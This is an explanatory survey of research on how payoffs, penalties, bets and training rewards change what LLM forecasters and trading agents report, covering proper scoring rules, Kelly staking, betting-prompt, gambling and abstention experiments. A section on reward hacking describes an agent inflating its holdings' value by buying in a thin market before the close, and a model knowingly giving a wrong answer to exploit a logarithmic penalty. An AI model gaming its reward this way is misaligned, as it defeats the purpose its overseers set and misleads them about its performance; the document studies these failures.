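# Incentives for AI forecasters and traders: how payoffs, penalties, stakes and rankings change what they report

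## Reports, payoffs and the three ways an incentive reaches an AI forecaster

Researchers, companies and traders use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to estimate the probabilities of future events. Some of these systems only answer a question in a prompt. Others search the news, run code, combine the answers of several copies of a model and place a bet. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts all of them as forecasting agents, as long as the language model contributes to a prediction that someone can later score against the outcome.

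Many of the questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts on events. In the usual contract, a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not (Levy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*). A price of 62 cents therefore implies a probability of about 62%, and anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy.

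Unlike a human trader, an LLM has no bank account and doesn't spend what it wins. People still attach payoffs to it in several ways: play money in the prompt, a score in training, a place on a leaderboard, or real capital in an account that somebody else owns. Researchers disagree about whether such payoffs change its forecasts, and how.

### What a system reports and what it believes

A system's report is the probability, answer, bet or trade it puts out. Its belief is the probability that best explains how it acts. Researchers can't observe the belief directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour. For example, if a weather forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain and then leaves home without an umbrella, she probably thinks rain is less likely than she said.

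Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make that inference statistically. They ask a model 16 questions about each of several hundred cases, such as patients who may have kidney disease. Some questions call for a probability, some for a yes-or-no decision, and some for a decision under a stated penalty for error or at stated betting odds. They then look for a single hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case that accounts for all the answers. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief if, when inferred from some of the answers, it predicts the others well; otherwise, attributing a belief to the model adds little.

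One of their examples is a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is worth taking at any probability above a third. Such a model may have no stable belief about the event, or it may have one that it expresses on a different scale in each kind of answer.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different check. The researchers ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. They then test whether the decision helps predict the truth beyond what the stated probability predicts. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% but orders tests mainly for the group that turns out to be ill. The decisions then contain information that the reports left out, so 30% cannot have been the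 belief behind them.

Suppose a system reports 70% without a payoff and 90% with one. The payoff may have led the system to search longer and change its belief, or it may have inflated the report without changing the belief. We can't tell which happened from the two reports alone.

### Payoff rules and honest reports

A payoff rule turns a report and an outcome into points, money or training reward. Some natural-looking rules reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis on how to form and elicit beliefs under constraints, gives the example of a meteorologist who reports a probability p of rain and earns p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. That seems fair, since she earns more the more probability she gave to what happened. But suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Her expected payment is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which grows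 all the way to p = 1. An honest 70% earns her 0.58 on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.70. Under this linear score the best report is 100% for every belief above one half and 0% for every belief below it. (A bet at even odds has the same shape, which complicates any attempt to read confidence from the size of a stake.)

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport because no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster actually believes. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier first took up the problem in 1950, when he looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and the computer scientist John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

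Brier's own solution is still the usual one for yes-or-no events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. To see why it is proper, take a forecaster with belief q who reports p. She expects the event with probability q, in which case she loses (1 − p)², and its absence with probability 1 − q, in which case she loses p². *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, starts from the same expectation with the sign reversed. Her expected loss is

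q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the loss that comes from her uncertainty about the event. It does not contain p, so no choice of report can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the extra loss from reporting something other than her belief. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the only best report is her actual belief.

With q = 0.7, a report of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A report of 1.0 adds (1.0 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which brings the loss to 0.30. Levy notes that an unskilled forecaster gets 0.25 by answering 50% to everything, so a person who is 70% sure has a lower expected loss reporting 50% than 100%.

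The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It charges the forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Expected scores for someone with a belief of 70% look like this under the three rules:

| Report | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
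| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

The same report is best under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, but the two penalize bad reports differently. The Brier loss on a single forecast never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic loss is infinite when an event forecast at 100% doesn't happen. Both scores are widely used. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as training rewards.

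The derivation applies to a forecaster who wants the best expected score. Economists who pay human subjects with such rules assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues consider a similar assumption hard to justify for an LLM, and they doubt that an experimenter can credibly offer a model an incentive in a simulation. Propriety therefore predicts a system's behaviour only if something makes the system pursue the score. The score must also be the whole payoff. If an organiser computes Brier scores and then gives a prize to whoever ranks first, the forecaster's payoff is the prize, and the derivation no longer applies.

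A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues note that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, not individually, and that about 30% of such events should fail to happen even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into about ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. They call this average the expected calibration error.

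A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If 70 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 70% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster answers 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 50% on the other fifty, of which 25 do. She is just as well calibrated, but her score is 0.17, which is lower and therefore better, because she has separated likelier events from less likely ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and this separation, which helps explain its popularity in benchmarks of AI forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents one such benchmark, Prophet Arena, which tests LLM forecasters live.

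### Three channels

A payoff can reach a forecasting system through its prompt, through its training, or through the person who runs it.

An incentive can reach an AI forecaster through its prompt, as text describing the payoff. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three LLMs predict whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, he told them to focus on accuracy. In the other, he gave each a million units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, asked for a stake on every prediction and told them to maximise their final balance. "Nothing about the underlying model weights changes," he writes. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to text. A model is frozen if its weights stay the same while an experimenter varies its instructions or payoffs. Todasco's models received results after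 each round and could improve between rounds, but only because the text they were given had grown longer.

Prompts that state payoffs often let the model abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for a penalty of 9 and just over 99% for a penalty of 100. A frozen model that applied this rule would abstain more as the penalty rose.

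In training, the payoff is a number that an algorithm uses to change the model's weights. The model doesn't need to be told what the payoff is. Levy describes a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates many answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the weights to make answers like the above-average ones more probable and answers like the below-average ones less probable. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains forecasting agents on live questions. Its reward is the negative of the Brier score, with −1 for an unusable answer, and the researchers save a new version of the model after each day of training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses one minus the Brier score on Polymarket questions. It gives two reasons for this choice: the score is strictly proper, and its bounded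 range keeps the training signal from swinging wildly.

A proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities on average over many questions, but training proceeds one outcome at a time. Levy's example is the question of whether a fair die will land on six, where the best report is 1/6. If the die lands on six, that training step gives the highest reward to an answer of 100% and penalises the correct one. A small or unlucky sample of questions can therefore teach a model to report something other than honest probabilities.

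A payoff to the operator is money or reputation for the person or firm that runs the system. Someone who runs a trading bot and keeps its profits will respond to last month's results by, for example, replacing the model, rewriting the prompt, halving the bets or switching the bot off. This changes the bot's output even though the model itself never received a payoff.

It is hard to say how much an operator's choices matter when the model stays the same. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) kept one model, one set of tools and one prompt template, and varied only how several copies of the model worked together on 100 Polymarket questions. They split each arrangement's Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Three of their five predictions about those parts came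 out in the expected direction, but the differences between pairs of arrangements were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study also did not include payoffs to operators. It illustrates one kind of choice an operator can make, but gives only weak evidence of how much that choice matters.

When a model's output changes along with a payoff, what we can conclude depends on which of these channels the payoff came through. The claim "the incentive changed the output, not the model" is true of a payoff in the prompt, because the text changes while the weights stay the same. How a frozen model responds to talk of money or penalties still depends on its earlier training, but the experiment does not alter that. The claim is false of a training reward, which works by changing the model, and the change persists in later conversations that mention no payoff. For a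 payoff to the operator, the claim holds if she keeps the model and changes the prompt or the size of the bets, but fails if she switches to another model, even though no training took place.

In practice, the three channels operate together. A trading firm might write "maximise profit" into the prompt, train the model on last year's trades and drop any version that loses money. If the firm then had a good year, it could not tell which of the three had worked. An experiment has to hold two of them constant to isolate the effect of the third.

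### When the reward misses its purpose

Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a developer rewards a trading agent each evening for the value of its holdings at the last traded price. The agent can raise that value without forecasting any better by buying a few more contracts in a nearly empty market just before the close.

A proper scoring rule can still reward a deliberately wrong answer when it is only one part of a larger payoff. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method by Damani and colleagues in which a model gives an answer and a confidence, scores 1 if the answer is correct, and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the result. The guide warns that a logarithmic penalty would open a loophole. If the model has an even chance of being right, a sincere answer with 50% confidence scores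 an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 under the squared (Brier) penalty, but 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under the logarithmic one. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0 under both. The logarithmic score is still proper for the confidence alone, but because the model also chooses the answer, it can score higher by giving one it knows is wrong.

### Where the views part

There are three views of how an incentive affects an AI forecaster's reports. The first is that stating a payoff to a model changes its reports without any further training, and Todasco's pilot is an early attempt to show this. The second is that models respond to the wording of a prompt and not to the payoff in it. Wang and colleagues found that abstention stayed almost flat as the penalty rose, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a line naming the option to abstain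 affected small open models far more than the threshold did. The third is that a reward works only when developers train the model on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) takes this approach after finding that 11 leading models rarely abstained in response to stated penalties. The views disagree about whether reports change with the size of a payoff when the wording stays fixed, whether a model that fails to respond lacks a usable probability or fails to act on one, and whether more capable models behave differently. Smolin and Wilder report that the most capable models show far fewer contradictions when the same decision is framed in different ways.

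## The case that a betting payoff changes what an unchanged model reports

The main argument for giving an unchanged model something to bet is that the size of its bet can show how sure it is. A model that only answers "yes" to a forecasting question gives the same output whether it is 55% or 95% sure. If it also has to bet on the answer, it must choose an amount, and a sensible bettor puts more on the answers it is surer of. A bolder version adds that the prospect of winning or losing coins makes the model forecast better.

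Todasco suggests two reasons why this could work. A stated goal and a running balance may direct the model's attention to what it could gain or lose, which a general instruction to be accurate doesn't do. The stake also gives the model a separate way to express its confidence, as a number that other software can read more easily than a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure".

### How much a bettor should stake

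What a stake reveals depends on what the bettor is trying to maximise. Suppose she believes that an answer is right with probability p and can bet on it at even odds, so that she wins her stake s if it is right and loses s if it is wrong. Her expected gain is

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

When p is above 0.5, every extra coin she stakes adds the same positive amount to this expectation. A bettor who wants the most money on average therefore stakes as much as the rules allow. A stake of 100 coins gains 20 on average at p = 0.6 and 80 at p = 0.9, but the best stake is the limit in both cases. Like a report under the linear score, her stake shows only which side of 50% her belief is on.

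Staking the limit can also bankrupt her quickly. If the limit is her whole bankroll and she stakes it five times in a row at p = 0.6, her expected final wealth is about 2.5 times what she started with, but she has a 92% chance of losing everything.

Most serious gamblers worry about ruin, and the Kelly rule is the standard way to take it into account. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the idea goes back to Bernoulli, and John Kelly of Bell Labs rediscovered it in the 1950s. The bettor maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth instead of her expected wealth. If she stakes a fraction f of her bankroll at even odds, she wants the largest value of

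p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It is zero when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), so f = 2p − 1. She should stake 20% of her bankroll at p = 0.6 and 80% at p = 0.9. Over many such bets, her bankroll would grow by about 2% per bet at p = 0.6 and about 44% at p = 0.9. For other odds, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the fraction as (rp − (1 − p))/r, where r is the profit on each coin staked if the bet wins.

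We can also use the Kelly rule in reverse to infer a bettor's probability from their stake. A bettor who follows the rule and stakes 20% of their bankroll at even odds must believe that p is 60%. If a model followed the rule, we could infer its probability from every bet, and the case for betting prompts would be about as strong as it could be.

People who use the rule rarely follow it exactly, because overconfident bettors do badly under it. A bettor who thinks her chance is 70% when it is really 60% will stake 40% of her bankroll each time. Her bankroll will shrink slightly in the long run, even though every bet favours her. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes the usual remedy of staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount, but this makes stakes harder to interpret. Someone who stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount at p = 0.9 puts down 20%, the same as a full Kelly bettor at p = 0.6.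 We can still use one bettor's stakes to see which answers she is surer of, but we need to know her rule to turn them into probabilities.

### Todasco's experiment

Todasco's pilot is the most direct test of betting prompts. He used GPT-5 to generate 100 maths and logic questions with checkable answers, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Six models answered all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R2 and DeepSeek R1 answered 90% to 97% correctly, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38% right and Gemma 2 2B got 22%.

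Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each answer would be right. They saw the question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. Each run had four rounds of 25 questions and produced 600 predictions. Each predictor did three runs with bets and three without, so each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

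In the control condition, the predictor answered yes or no and added a reason of up to about 20 words. In the betting condition, it also staked between 1 and 100,000 LLMCoin on every prediction at even odds, starting from a bankroll of 1,000,000. The total staked in a round could not exceed its current bankroll. After each round, both groups saw the results, and the betting group also saw its new balance.

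Betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and control runs 79.1% (p = .089). In other words, if betting made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in about 9% of such experiments. The gain was 4.0 percentage points for Grok, 2.3 for Qwen and 0.8 for Mistral. It differed a good deal by round:

| Round | Control accuracy | Betting accuracy | Average bankroll after the round |
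|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% | 2.6 million |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 4.3 million |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% | 6.7 million |

The stakes gave a clearer result than the accuracy figures. The more a predictor bet, the more often it was right:

| Stake (LLMCoin) | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
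| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Todasco concludes that fictional money did little to make the models smarter but made their confidence visible.

### Did the payoff do it?

The control group couldn't state its confidence as a number and could at most hint at it in the short reason it wrote for each prediction. If Todasco had asked that group to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, without any coins, he might have seen the same pattern. The answer format and the payoff changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them revealed the confidence.

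The prompts also differed in other ways. The model was a "careful forecaster" aiming for as many correct predictions as possible in the control prompt, and an "expert gambler and forecaster" aiming for the largest possible bankroll in the betting prompt. The betting group also got its results in coins. A cleaner design would keep the role and output format fixed and vary only the payout, for example two coins per coin staked in one group and half a coin in another.

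The accuracy figures offer limited support for the bolder claim that betting improves forecasts. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds in the betting runs and by 2.9 points in the control runs, a statistically significant difference (p = .011). But nearly half of that difference arises because the betting runs were 4.1 points behind the control runs in round 1, before either group had received feedback.

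Still, the betting group led by between four and five points in each of the three later rounds. Defenders of the view can reasonably say that an effect should appear in these rounds, since losing coins may make a mistake stand out more than a line in a results table would.

The betting runs seem to have moved towards a simple rule of always predicting "right" for the four strong models and "wrong" for the two weak ones, Gemma and Haiku. This rule would have scored 86.2% over the whole experiment, better than either group and close to the betting group's last round. The betting runs predicted that the strong models would be right about 98% of the time and that Gemma and Haiku would be right about 30% of the time, compared with nearly 48% for Gemma and Haiku in the control runs. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the older models, the group that contains Gemma and Haiku. Four of the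 nine betting runs finished on an identical 89.3%, as we would expect if they had settled on the same rule. Finding this rule requires the results of earlier rounds, which the control group also had.

The link between stakes and accuracy is also weaker than it looks in the table, because stakes grew with the bankroll. Bets were typically larger in round 4 than in round 1, and predictions were also more accurate. Pooling the rounds would therefore produce some correlation even if the stakes within each round were random. But some of the stakes did carry information about accuracy, since the largest bets were right 98.8% of the time and no round averaged better than 87.2%.

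We can get a rough idea of how much by looking at the money. A predictor that splits its whole bankroll equally over a round's 150 bets, and gets a share a of them right, multiplies its bankroll by 2a. If we apply this to the accuracy of each betting run, round by round, equal stakes would have produced an average final bankroll of about 7.0 million. The real average was 6.7 million. Equal stakes would have earned more in five of the nine runs, including all three of Grok's, but less in all three of Qwen's. This agrees with Todasco's impression that Qwen came closest to a disciplined Kelly bettor. (The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Some may have kept part of their bankroll in reserve, which reduces winnings without making the stakes less informative.)

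The bet sizes suggest that the models were not maximising their expected balance. With a million coins and 150 bets to place, a predictor doing so would have bet the maximum of 100,000 on its ten or so surest predictions and one coin on each of the rest. As its bankroll grew, it could have placed roughly 15 maximum bets in the second round, 26 in the third and 43 in the fourth, for a total of about 850 across all four rounds and nine runs. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more, and four-fifths of their bets were between 1,001 and 40,000.

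The predictors did not maximise expected coins, and their stakes were more informative as a result. If they had, they would have bet only the maximum or the minimum. Graded stakes make more sense for a bettor who dislikes risk, and a Kelly bettor with 150 simultaneous bets would also spread its money across them. But the prompt didn't mention risk. Either training had made the models somewhat cautious, or they were imitating how human gamblers tend to write about their bets. In one of its runs, Qwen staked a single coin on every question in the first round, which fits neither a maximiser of expected coins nor a Kelly bettor with any confidence in its answers.

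The study has some smaller problems too. Todasco originally chose Kimi K2 as the third predictor but replaced it with Qwen after it repeatedly failed to finish the betting runs, so the comparison includes only models that could finish them. In three of the betting runs, the model slightly overspent its bankroll. Nine runs per condition is also a very small sample, as Todasco stresses.

### Slot machines and self-set goals

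With casino games, researchers can change one line of a prompt at a time and see how the bets change. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* Two have open weights (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and four are commercial (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small GPT models). The researchers use "addiction" only as a label for a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that the models crave anything.

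In their first game, a slot machine pays three times the stake with 30% probability. The player gets back 90 cents per dollar on average, so a player who wants the highest expected balance should stop immediately. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the rest the model chose its own bets. The researchers varied which of five lines appeared in the prompt. One told the model to set its own target balance, one told it to maximise its reward, one gave the payout, one gave the odds, and one hinted at a hidden pattern. Each combination of prompt lines and betting rule ran for 50 games per model, or 3,200 in total.

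The target line and the reward line each led to more betting when the model could choose its stake. On Llama and Gemma, the two models with a reported estimate, each line raised the average bet by about five percentage points of the remaining balance. This supports the view that text alone can change what an unchanged model bets. However, a model that worked out the odds and followed the instruction to "maximise your reward" would have bet less.

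The second game separates the two lines more clearly. On each turn the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles, each of which lost 10% of the stake on average. They differed only in risk, from a 50% chance of a small win to a 10% chance of a large one. Without a target line, models went bankrupt in just under 19% of games, whether or not the prompt told them to maximise their reward. With the target line, they went bankrupt in almost 36%. The size of the effect varied a lot between models:

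| Model | Bankrupt without a self-set target | Bankrupt with a self-set target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The target line doesn't change what any gamble pays. It gives the model a reason to keep playing, and in about half of the games the model then raised its target during play. A stricter way of counting targets puts that share between a quarter and a little over a third. Asking for more reward, which is what a betting payoff amounts to, made no difference to bankruptcies in this game.

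Among prompts with the same number of added lines, bankruptcies were only slightly less common when the slot-machine prompt gave both the payout and the chance of winning. Stating explicitly that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best had a larger effect. In games where the model chose its own bets, bankruptcies fell from 82% to 47% for Llama, from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to 0% for Gemma. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this version of the test. These results suggest that the models could act on a conclusion about the payoff when given it, but often did not draw that conclusion from the numbers.

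The slot machine results also show a problem with interpreting stakes as confidence, since larger bets can reflect recent wins and losses. The chance of winning was 30% in every round, so a bettor had no reason to vary her stake between rounds, but the models did. When they were free to choose their bets, they increased the share of their balance at risk by an average of 58% after a single loss and by 28% after a win. With fixed $10 bets, the share rose by only 10% after a loss, and that happened automatically because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance.

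Lee and colleagues traced most of the bankruptcies to this habit of revising the stake. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when its bet was fixed at $70, in 5% when it could choose any stake up to $70 but had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Its average bet in the last case was much lower, at about $31, but it no longer stopped after the first loss, so it lost its money through many moderate bets.

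Todasco's change of role, from careful forecaster to expert gambler, may also matter. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a slot-machine experiment in which GPT-4.1 played as people in different economic circumstances. The assigned identity had an extremely large effect on how long the model kept playing. The model also rated the risk it was taking, but these ratings did not predict bet size in the expected direction. If an identity alone can change gambling this much, some of the difference between Todasco's two groups could come from the word "gambler".

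### Evidence from newer models

All the models Lee and colleagues tested are small or old by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the goal-setting experiments on models released in 2026. Two studies look at how newer models bet, but neither tests the same prompts.

Grady and colleagues gave five models a bankroll and the betting odds for every match of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, and told them to maximise the bankroll's long-run growth. The models could write code and analyse decades of past results. Each model played the season five times. Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy.

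Nearly all of the models discussed the Kelly rule in their reasoning, but many did not use it. In nine runs the researchers found no principled method for sizing bets, and in seven the model wrote code for the Kelly rule but never ran it when placing a bet. Kimi wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but then put 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton, apparently by accident. Inferring Kimi's belief from that stake would suggest that it was almost certain of the result.

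The stronger models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently staked a fraction of the Kelly amount and lost 11.2% on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out that it could not beat the bookmakers and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, so it could not stake nothing. This was the right response to the payoff, because a bankroll can only grow under the Kelly rule if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds, and the bookmakers' margin of around 5% makes growth harder still. But every run had the same goal, so there is no comparison group to show how much of this behaviour the stated payoff caused.

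Poker provides a better test of whether the size of the payoff matters. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six copies of the same model play no-limit Texas Hold'em against each other. Two players must place bets, called blinds, before each hand. The researchers raised the larger blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and then 200, while every player still started with 1,000 chips, so entering a hand took up to 20 times as many chips. They ran 30 sessions of 100 hands at each level for each of six recent models.

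Five of the six models entered fewer hands as the blinds went up, and raised less often before the first shared cards. Each time the blinds increased, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered about 4.8 percentage points fewer hands, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.9 points fewer and GPT-5.4 2.3 points fewer. GPT-5.4 started as the boldest player, entering around 45% of hands, and mainly cut back on raising. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, but it was already the most cautious of the six, so it had less room to cut back.

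This is better evidence than Todasco's that unchanged models respond to what a bet costs, because the researchers changed the amounts without giving the models a new role or goal. It is less clear that the models responded well. Higher blinds make entering a hand more expensive, but they also make the pot larger and folding more costly, so playing fewer hands is not obviously the best strategy. The researchers also reduced one player's chips without changing anyone else's. Most models became more careful when short of chips, whereas the older models at the slot machine had risked a larger share of their money after a loss.

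## The case that models follow the wording and ignore the size of the penalty

A prompt that states a penalty for wrong answers also reminds the model that it may decline to answer. If the model then becomes more cautious, we can't tell whether the penalty or the reminder caused the change. Some researchers think it was mostly the reminder.

Most of the evidence that models follow the wording and ignore the size of the penalty comes from tests in which a model can either answer a question or abstain. These tests are useful because we can calculate exactly how a given penalty should affect the decision.

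### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If a model thinks its answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c)L = c(1 + L) − L.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence c should then answer only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 10, this threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If the penalty is 3, the threshold falls to 0.75 and the same model should answer.

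| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Expected score from answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 91% | −1.2 |
| 100 | 99% | −19.2 |

A test can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as it should with a penalty of 3. In general, a model should make the same choices under a penalty of L as under an abstention reward of L/(1 + L).

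### Writing the scoring rule into the question

The first row of the table describes most AI benchmarks. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this kind of grading for much of the confident fabrication in chatbots. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher, so developers who choose models by score end up choosing guessers.

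In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose putting the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". They argue that a model that knows how wrong answers are penalised should be able to decide when to guess, as a student can in an exam.

Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each prompt stated a threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% and the matching reward for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. They also scored better at the 50% threshold, which corresponds to a penalty of 1, when the prompt stated the rule. GPT-5 averaged 0.18 with the rule stated, compared with 0.05 when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it. For Grok 4, stating the rule raised the score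 from 0.02 to 0.22.

At the two highest thresholds, however, all four models had negative scores once the researchers converted the rewards back into penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that gets a share a of its answers right averages a(1 + L) − L per answer, which is negative only if a is below the threshold. So even when the prompt told the models to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of their answers were right.

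Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. A model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time could follow the rule perfectly and still lose points. But a model with accurate confidence would also lose points if it applied a much lower threshold than the one in the prompt, and we can't tell from the scores which happened.

The rising abstention rate is still evidence against the strongest claim, that the number has no effect. Part of the rise may come from a change in wording, because the 0% prompt told the models never to abstain. The other three prompts differed only in the number. Those three also stated the threshold, so the models could follow an instruction without working out what a payoff implied.

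### A thousandfold range of penalties

Wang and colleagues left that calculation to the model. Their prompt gave the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and the reply "ABSTAIN", but not the confidence threshold for answering. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1, where a model should answer if it is more than 9% sure, to 100, where it should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions from the benchmarks GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts in many fields).

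The models answered almost every question at every penalty, when they should have declined more often as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also stayed nearly the same, which is reassuring because the size of the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. A model that lowered its stated confidence as the penalty rose would be reporting less honestly.

The researchers then took the decision away from the models. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold, and otherwise counted it as an abstention. To make scores comparable across penalties, they divided each score by 1 + L. On this scale, abstaining on everything scores 0, and getting everything wrong scores close to −1 when the penalty is large. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the average over the ten models rose from −0.73 to −0.19. Six of the models show the range:

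| Model | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule applied to its stated confidence | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | −0.61 | −0.03 | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 | 89% |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | −0.79 | −0.37 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 | 85% |

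Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and failed to act on it. This is partly true, but even with the rule, none of the ten models quite reached a score of zero, so abstaining on every question would still have been better. Their stated confidence was much too high. GPT-4.1-mini was 91% confident on average, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points, which suggests that it was right on only about 7% of the questions. When accuracy is that low, almost any rule that makes a model answer less often will improve its score.

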